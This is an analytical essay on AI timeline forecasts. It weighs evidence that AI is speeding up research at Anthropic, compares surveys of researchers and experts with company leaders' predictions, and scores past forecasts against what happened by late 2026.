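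Much of the evidence for these inputs comes from Anthropic. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that its contributors merged 2.5 times as much code per day in the last quarter of 2025 as in 2021–2024, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times as much in the second. Anthropic also says that Claude writes 80% of the company's code.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much more useful work researchers would do if they produced eight times as much code. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much useful work. The result hardly changes if coding and other research tasks can partly replace each other, or if each is of little use without the other. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mainly speeds up the writing of unimportant code.

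But a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In an early METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and researchers get only about twice as much done. People also write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as one that diagrams every task in a project. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

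Even that would not make research as a whole 2.5 times as fast, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

speed of research = (labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

If compute stays the same and researchers get 2.8 times as much done, research goes 1.77 times as fast. To double its speed, researchers would have to get about 3.5 times as much done.

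Staff surveys are weaker evidence than code counts. A METR trial in early 2025 found that developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Models have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge the effect. In a later survey of technical workers (METR 2026), the median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value.

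Anthropic's survey in spring 2026 found a typical speed-up of four times. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt asked what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and thought the results were weak evidence about risk because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. If staff always exaggerated to the same degree, the estimated growth rate would be less distorted than the estimated level, but their enthusiasm for AI may have grown along with its abilities.

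Anthropic has also published a graph showing how many of its research and development tasks AI can do at various levels of automation. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the graph and found that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the remaining tasks may be harder to automate, and a few of them could slow down research as a whole. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and none of the other 10%, research would go at most ten times as fast.

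### Choosing experiments

Coding is also a shrinking part of researchers' work. Wiblin notes that as AI takes over the programming, staff spend more of their time on work that needs other skills, and AI could lag years behind in some of them. One of these skills is research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running.

In spring 2026 AI was helping less with this skill than with programming. In a passage that Kwa quotes, Anthropic wrote in April that AI was mainly speeding up the engineering in its research, not the judgement.

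When METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably could not carry out frontier research projects lasting several weeks fully and reliably on its own. One task is little evidence, though, and newer models may choose better.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Surveys and code counts are indirect evidence, because a forecast depends on whether AI models are improving faster. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined this question from inside the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

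The resulting estimate, about twice the earlier pace and plausibly 1.3 to 3 times, applies only to well-specified tasks. METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, was already a period of faster progress, since Ho and colleagues found that progress across the field sped up around April 2024.

The main published measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these results:

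| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR has two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would not cast doubt on the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right, because the estimate relies partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change in the rate.

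METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is much harder to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. This is consistent with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, which it released in April. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and credited the gains it could identify to human research.

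Anthropic said it redacted most of METR's best evidence to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore examine at least part of the case that progress doubled, but they largely have to trust METR's judgement on how much of the increase came from AI.

Anthropic's own estimate was slightly lower. Its public report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version had a central estimate just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private report.

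A company can double its research speed long before AI can do the research alone. In September, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

### The forecasts of November 2026

On November 10, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to revise their forecasts. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This roughly matches METR's figures, since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive of the three.

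They then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much extra speed-up each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
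| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task, and so could automate all white-collar work. In August, Kokotajlo had given only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

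The agreement between the methods is less impressive than the table suggests. Several depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic has published about itself, so an error in those sources would affect several dates at once. The February 2027 date also comes from rare runs of a model that gave the result a low probability. Keeping only the runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the dates later.

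If a model gave a measured result a very low probability, the model may have been too conservative, the measurement may be too high, or both. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If the true acceleration is at the low end of METR's range, 1.3, and AI causes 80% of it, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range. Lifland and colleagues' forecast is reasonable given METR's central estimate, but it implies more certainty about 2027 than METR's range supports.

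### How much faster researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done, because better models come partly from larger training runs, which AI research doesn't directly speed up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to calculate how much more researchers would have to get done. On Ho and colleagues' figures, capabilities rose by 0.55 units a year, with about 0.3 coming from algorithms and 0.25 from training compute. To double the total to 1.1 while compute still provides 0.25, algorithms would have to provide 0.85, or about 2.8 times as much as before.

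Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the speedup in algorithmic progress. Researchers also need compute to test new algorithms. If labour and compute matter equally and compute stays on trend, doubling or tripling algorithmic progress takes four to nine times as much labour. Problems also get harder as researchers solve the easier ones, which happens sooner when they work faster. After several months, keeping up the doubled pace might take ten times as much labour. Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside.

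Anthropic's staff reported something like this in informal Slack polls, where they used emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their own work. The reported speedup reached 12 times in October 2026. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but METR treats these polls as very loose evidence.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that such a large speed-up is implausible. Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, but changed position within three weeks. By Tadepalli's calculation, if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, to losing its best AI models. Tadepalli suspects that the researchers would disagree.

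When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. By Greenblatt's formula, a model worth 30% of the compute makes research (1 ÷ 0.7)^0.45, or 1.17, times as fast. Making researchers about 1.3 times as fast would have the same effect. On that basis, Tadepalli estimates that AI makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, though the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

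It should be higher, because the question compared the best AI with GPT-5.2, a capable model from December 2025, which left out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. OpenAI's researchers may also benefit less from AI than Anthropic's do. But the OpenAI researchers had to weigh AI against something they value, which is more demanding than naming a multiple. Their answers are a good reason to doubt the figure of 12, and they make it less likely that AI alone explains a doubling.

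Because research problems get harder over time, progress can keep accelerating without more chips only if each improvement in AI adds more research ability than the next improvement requires. Davidson's model assumes this, and so reaches superintelligence in about a year. If problems get harder faster than AI improves, the present acceleration will fade. One year of faster progress at one company isn't enough to show which is happening.

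### Compute for experiments

Anthropic may also have given its researchers more computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but training the final model and testing ideas for it are separate uses of chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, November 28, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, since they have more ideas to test. Some of the staff METR interviewed described running many more experiments at once.

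Suppose AI lets researchers do twice as much work and the company also doubles their compute. By Greenblatt's formula, research then goes twice as fast (2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2), and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration. If that 80% divides between labour and compute in the same way, AI's own share is 44%, and the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.4 instead of 1.7.

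Tadepalli assumes that extra compute costs the same however much a company uses. In a tight market it probably costs more, because a company has to take chips for experiments from customers or training runs, or buy new ones at high prices. In that case, Anthropic would have added less compute, and AI would deserve more of the credit. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement considerably by publishing how much compute it added.

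One can fairly credit AI with the past year's extra experiments, since they became worth running only because AI had made researchers more productive. But a forecaster needs to know whether the gain can happen again. A company can move chips from other work to experiments only until the other work runs short of them. After that, experiments can grow only as fast as the company's total supply of chips. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but the public version leaves out its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

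AI could also get more out of the same chips by choosing better experiments. If better choices made each experiment twice as informative, the effect would be like doubling compute. That would make research about 1.37 times as fast, by Greenblatt's formula. Limited compute for experiments may therefore slow the feedback loop without stopping it, if AI's research taste improves enough.

Competition between companies also suggests a smaller speed-up, though this evidence is weaker. Google DeepMind has closed much of the gap in public models since the spring. If AI-assisted research were already decisive, the companies with the best internal models should be pulling away. Tadepalli takes DeepMind's progress as a sign that AI's help doesn't yet determine who leads, though DeepMind may still be behind in unreleased models.

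### From AI research to other work

METR's evidence concerns well-specified tasks at an AI company. Lifland and colleagues go further, predicting that AI will beat experts at virtually everything, perhaps within months of a Superhuman AI Researcher. Tadepalli points out that people who expect a long wait for AGI mostly dispute this step from AI research to everything else. They think AI will need data from other kinds of work, and METR's report contains no evidence about how quickly AI could get that data.

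A superhuman researcher might find ways for AI to learn from far fewer examples, as people do, which would reduce the need for new data. Aschenbrenner relied on this feedback loop in 2024. But some of the data that AI lacks takes time to produce. An AI that could improve its own learning algorithm overnight would still have to wait until next summer to find out whether a café had hired the right manager, unless it could simulate the outcome accurately enough.

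## What experts expect, and how past forecasts have scored

Most AI experts expect AGI decades later than the forecasters who built on METR's findings at Anthropic. Leaders of AI companies mostly expect it within a few years. Nearly all of these dates are still in the future, so nobody can say yet who is right. But the same groups have made shorter-term forecasts about test scores, revenue and scientific results, and the dates for many of those have passed.

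### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest record of expert opinion comes from Grace and colleagues, who have asked authors at leading AI conferences since 2016 when machines will outperform people at every task and when they could take over every occupation. The combined answers gave even odds by these dates:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
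| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier over the next 15 months or so, when ChatGPT came out. The 2023 survey included researchers from six conferences and journals instead of two, but respondents from the new ones had similar opinions, so the larger sample doesn't explain the change.

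Such a large jump suggests that researchers had not held their previous forecast very firmly. In both surveys they also estimated when AI would achieve 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, and those dates moved only one year earlier on average. Most of the dates were already less than ten years away, so they had less room to move earlier, but 11 of the 32 moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI more than their estimates for particular tasks.

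The next survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". Respondents had seen the first reasoning model, o1, but not the coding agents of late 2025. In the 21 months before publication, METR's time horizon would have doubled three times at the older rate and about five times at the faster one. Results this old help show how opinion changes, but they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

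### How the question changes the answer

Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take for the chance of AGI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the chance of AGI by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of machines beating humans at every task by about 2040, 17 years away. The second group's answers implied the same chance by about 2057, 34 years away. Because respondents were randomly assigned a version, the wording must have doubled the forecast wait. Perhaps mentioning a date 50 years ahead makes such a date seem reasonable. The published figure of 2047 combines both groups.

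The order of the questions may also help explain the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations. Before respondents estimated when every occupation would be automated, they had to do the same for four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job first probably leads people to give a later date for all occupations. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That 55-year range describes the respondents' uncertainty better than either median does.

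The choice of respondents matters about as much as the wording. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes people who had made forecasts about AI in 2025, many of them early in AI careers. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, 17 years earlier than the published researchers' date for the same threshold. People who volunteer to forecast AI are probably more likely than other researchers to think it will soon matter a great deal.

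80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that someone can publish good papers on one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the whole field. It treats the 2023 survey as evidence that many researchers considered AGI a realistic near-term possibility, but is sceptical of the exact dates.

### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids some of these problems by questioning the same people repeatedly. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments on world events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so their answers are probably more considered than those in most polls.

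The eighth survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

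The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 75%), which puts even odds in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two separate questions. The definition also pushes the date later, because a company might build AGI and keep it for its own use, or release it while most of the panel still disagreed about whether it qualified.

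Even so, the panel was fairly cautious. It gave a slightly later date than Grace and colleagues reported, although its members answered two and a half years later and its definition of AGI, which leaves out physical work, should be easier to meet.

Readers can also mistake a forecast of what a panel will conclude for the probability of an event. In the first survey, panel members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each one. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute first did. But someone who was certain of moderate progress might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*.

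### Why the dates keep moving

LEAP's members also forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the eighth survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so nearly all of the growth expected by December had already happened.

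Their forecast for eight-hour tasks may prove just as inaccurate. Experts gave even odds that AI would reach an 80% success rate on these tasks by 2030, and superforecasters gave even odds by 2028. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could already do tasks of about seven hours at that success rate, by the rough conversion from METR's 50% figure.

Opinions about AI's wider importance have changed less. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked members how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale of technological impact where level 8 is comparable to electricity. The average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three-quarters of those who answered both times stayed within one level of their first answer.

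Forecasting websites can react faster because people can revise their answers at any time. On Metaculus, where volunteers forecast public questions, the forecast for AGI moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues. This holds even for questions that require a robot to do physical work. Their early 2026 review puts prediction markets' central estimates in the 2030s.

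Sarma and colleagues think the shift is more convincing because it appears in surveys, markets and compute models. But these methods are less independent than they look, because forecasters read the same reports and one another's work. In November 2026, many people changed their forecast dates after METR's report on Anthropic. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) describes experts who now think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. According to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), even Dwarkesh Patel, who had considered the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

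Mowshowitz thinks an AI that can take over AI research has somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027. He agrees with the direction of the revisions but thinks people should have made many of them months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal progress. If so, people suddenly agreed in November mainly because they had started paying attention to evidence that was already available.

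### What company leaders expect

According to Wladawsky-Berger, industry leaders predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Anthropic made the most official of these predictions in March 2025, when it told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such a system as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work by itself for days or weeks, and able to run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. This is a much higher threshold than most definitions of AGI set.

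In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt proposed a test for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. Such an AI should be able to do AI research, scientific research that staff can do remotely, and most remote office jobs, all almost entirely without people. The forecast has failed if AI obviously can't do any of the three by the start of July 2027. Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because the trend in time horizons pointed to tasks of only 16 hours at the end of 2026.

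Greenblatt also worked out that, to be on the path Anthropic expected, by September 2026 AI would have to succeed more than half the time on engineering tasks at the company that would take a person many months. METR's time horizon for that month was 40 hours, and Greenblatt guessed that the horizon on Anthropic's tasks was half that, or 20 hours. If "many months" means at least three, or 500 hours of work, AI was behind by a factor of at least 25. Closing that gap would take at least 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half at the recent rate.

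Anthropic might reject the checkpoint because it was Greenblatt's reconstruction, but Anthropic's forecast does look likely to fail. Greenblatt was too pessimistic about the trend, though, since AI went well past the 16-hour mark three months before the end of the year.

Forecasts from Google DeepMind's co-founders are slightly later. Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). He uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, which is far easier than outdoing Nobel Prize winners. Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), but his definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test might be whether an AI trained only on what people knew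 in 1911 could come up with general relativity. Legg and Hassabis may therefore hold much the same view of AI's progress while naming different years.

All of these people have an interest in forecasting early dates, because such forecasts attract investors and staff and make their products seem more important. Anthropic published its forecast in a document meant to persuade a government to act. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to found or join an AI company, so even sincere leaders are an unrepresentative group. But they see unreleased models and internal data months before anyone else, so ignoring them would be a mistake.

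Bold public forecasts about AI have a poor record. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt judged that this had not happened, although the answer depends somewhat on which code counts. Anthropic's own share was still only 80% when published in 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled predictions as a hit, which was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

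Five predictions are far too few to give a reliable success rate, and the site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing ones. Altman's prediction missed fairly narrowly, since coding agents became useful to many programmers around the end of 2025. On this list, a prediction that was six months too early counts the same as one that was 20 years too early.

### Scoring the forecasts for 2025 and 2026

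Forecasts of measurable quantities give a better picture. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of results with what superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and Todd himself had expected. Todd had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so some of the forecasts were formal ones with a date attached:

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
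|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most people: about 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | About 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most people: 4% | 5.7% |
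| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. By his rule of thumb, things that leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

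Todd's rule multiplies the predicted wait by up to three. It turns Anthropic's March 2025 forecast into a range from late 2026 to early 2031, and extends Hassabis's two to three years to as many as nine, which would be 2035. The rule comes from much shorter forecasts, so it may not work for AGI, but it shows how a small bias over six months could become a large one over several years.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the fast trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use, equal steps in ability multiply a model's odds of success by the same amount. If each step doubles the odds, a model that starts at 2% will score about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. Someone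 who sees the first step and expects two more points each time will predict 14% after six steps.

This kind of error makes forecasters too pessimistic about benchmarks on which scores are low at the time of the forecast, as they were on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. Forecasters are not necessarily too pessimistic about other outcomes. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

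Cotra's forecasts for 2025 also erred in both directions. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she reported that she had overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark she forecast in December 2024. The main exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from about 2% to 24% a week after her forecast. She predicted that the leading companies' annualised revenue would grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. The starting figure may have been too low, which would explain part of the error.

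The accuracy of her forecasts for the end of 2026 varies a lot by measure. She expected the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by the autumn, so that forecast looks about right. But METR's update put the time horizon well above her median of 24 hours. She also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined $110 billion in annualised revenue in December, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had nearly reached that by July. A forecaster's accuracy on one measure therefore isn't much evidence of their accuracy on another.

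### A famous maths problem, 28 years early

The most striking miss was in mathematics, where the median estimate in the December 2024 survey was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000. AI solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, a draft by Brune and van Erven (2026), also lists the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, among those that mathematicians have since resolved with substantial help from AI.

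Other groups also expected slower progress than occurred. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of them gave 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30%. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the progress, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

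A forecaster whose median is 2054 could still give a 10% chance by 2027. But the survey's respondents were AI researchers forecasting their own field, less than two years before the event. Todd says he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new insight. Many researchers probably assumed the same.

The miss is a good reason to distrust researchers' late dates for other work that a program can check. It is a weaker reason to distrust their late dates for messy work such as running a café.

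### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to score because it describes events month by month. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues compared it with what had happened and found that events had moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would come 27 to 34 months after publication, between summer 2027 and early 2028. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at.

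Some individual measures differ greatly from the overall figure. The scenario had the biggest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Progress can therefore be behind the scenario on most measures but ahead on the research speedup, which matters most for the scenario's conclusion.

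Lifland and his co-authors graded their own forecasts, and they had to decide how to weigh very different events. The scenario also describes the single most likely course of events, or the mode. For AI forecasts, the mode comes earlier than the median because the possible delays are much longer than the possible advances. A reader who mistook the scenario for the authors' median forecast would therefore judge them too harshly when events came later than it described. The events so far are also the least dramatic part of the scenario. A forecaster could be right about 18 months of steady progress and quite wrong about what happens once AI takes over the research.

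### Aschenbrenner's claims after two and a half years

Aschenbrenner's essay of June 2024 made several claims that people can now check:

| What he expected | Position in December 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Models will learn to think for far longer | Reasoning before answering has been normal since o1 | Right |
| Models will use a computer as a person does | Agents handle code and files well and graphical programs less well | Mostly right |
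| Very long prompts will solve the onboarding problem | Users still write instructions and agents keep notes | Wrong so far |
| Effective compute will grow by 3 to 6 orders of magnitude in the four years to the end of 2027 | Recent trends imply 4.3 to 5.0 | On course |
| AI will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027 | AI does much of the engineering but can't run the research alone | Open |
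| AI will work as a "drop-in remote worker" | The best model completes 41% of freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index | Not yet |

The fourth row is based on training compute growing four- to sixfold a year and algorithms improving threefold a year. Together these multiply effective compute by 12 to 18 each year, or 1.1 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, which adds up to 4.3 to 5.0 orders of magnitude over four years. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary a lot, but Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 is plausible.

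He was also right that the shortage of internet text would not stop progress, though he had treated it as a real risk. Developers made up for much of the shortage with reinforcement learning, which has needed far more compute than the "small amount" he expected.

The deadline for his most important claim is a year away, in December 2027. If an AI can do a researcher's whole job by then, he will have predicted it three and a half years ahead, when most surveyed researchers didn't expect it that soon. If it can do all the programming but still needs people to choose the experiments, his supporters and critics will probably disagree about whether he was right, because he never said exactly what the AI had to be able to do. He also called 2027 plausible without giving a probability, which makes the forecast even harder to score.

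### What nobody can grade yet

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. Checking whether someone's 50% forecasts come true about half the time requires many forecasts, and each forecaster has only one date for AGI. Even a clear result may settle little. Greenblatt gave powerful AI a 6% chance of arriving on Anthropic's timeline and assumed that Anthropic had meant about 50%. If it doesn't arrive on time, that outcome was about 1.9 times as likely on Greenblatt's view as on Anthropic's (94% ÷ 50%), which is weak evidence. If it does, that outcome was more than eight times as likely on Anthropic's view (50% ÷ 6%), which would be strong evidence against the sceptics.

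The next 13 months will bring more such results than all the years before. Anthropic's deadline passes in July 2027, by Greenblatt's reading. Aschenbrenner's and Legg's dates, and the AI Futures Project's latest forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, all expire at the end of that year. The median dates from the large surveys are another two decades away, but people can check some of the surveys' smaller predictions sooner, such as the 2023 prediction that AI would have an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. The coding agents of late 2025 could probably do that already.

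It is also hard to tell from past forecasts which method works better, because few forecasters explain how they got their dates. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave years and probabilities. They also estimated how far their own area had progressed towards human level since they began working in it. Extending that rate gives a crude trend forecast, with a median of 19 more years, or about 2042. Nobody knows whether respondents used similar reasoning when they answered the main question.

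LEAP's members wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts in their first three surveys, so a researcher could sort the forecasts by method and score each group. Company leaders' forecasts have been more accurate than the superforecasters', but they are harder to classify by method. The leaders might have extended a trend, judged that their models had unused ability, or seen next year's model before anyone else.

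## The two methods applied to the same question

The record of past forecasts doesn't show which method works better, but a forecaster can use both to estimate when AI could do the whole job of an AI researcher, which is Aschenbrenner's threshold. This threshold suits the comparison because much of the job is software tasks, which METR can time.

| | From latent ability | From the trend in task length |
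|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What current models can do, which limits remain, how much each fix would add and how long it would take | METR's 40-hour horizon in September 2026, doubling every 3.6 months |
| Assumed threshold | The model can do the job once developers have removed the known limits | A 50% success rate on tasks of a chosen length |
| Date | 2027 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, which takes the year from a trend | Spring 2027 for a working month, about May 2028 for a working year |
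| Weakest step | Nobody has measured how far current models are from doing the job | Nobody has shown that any task length is equivalent to the job |

The weak step in each method comes from not knowing what a researcher does beyond well-specified software tasks. The obvious candidate is choosing experiments. A latent-ability forecaster assumes that models can nearly do this already, while a trend forecaster assumes that a long enough software task includes it.

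### Converting a gain into time

A latent gain doesn't come with a date, so comparing it with a trend requires a common unit. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, it grows by *gᵗ* in *t* years. A fix that helps as much as multiplying training compute by some gain is therefore worth

t = ln(gain) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

*From GPT-4 to AGI* assumes growth of about tenfold a year. At that rate, a compute-equivalent gain of 5 equals about 8 months of growth, and a gain of 20 equals about 16 months. Greenblatt's guess that more thinking would be worth 6 to 12 months corresponds to a gain of roughly 3 to 10.

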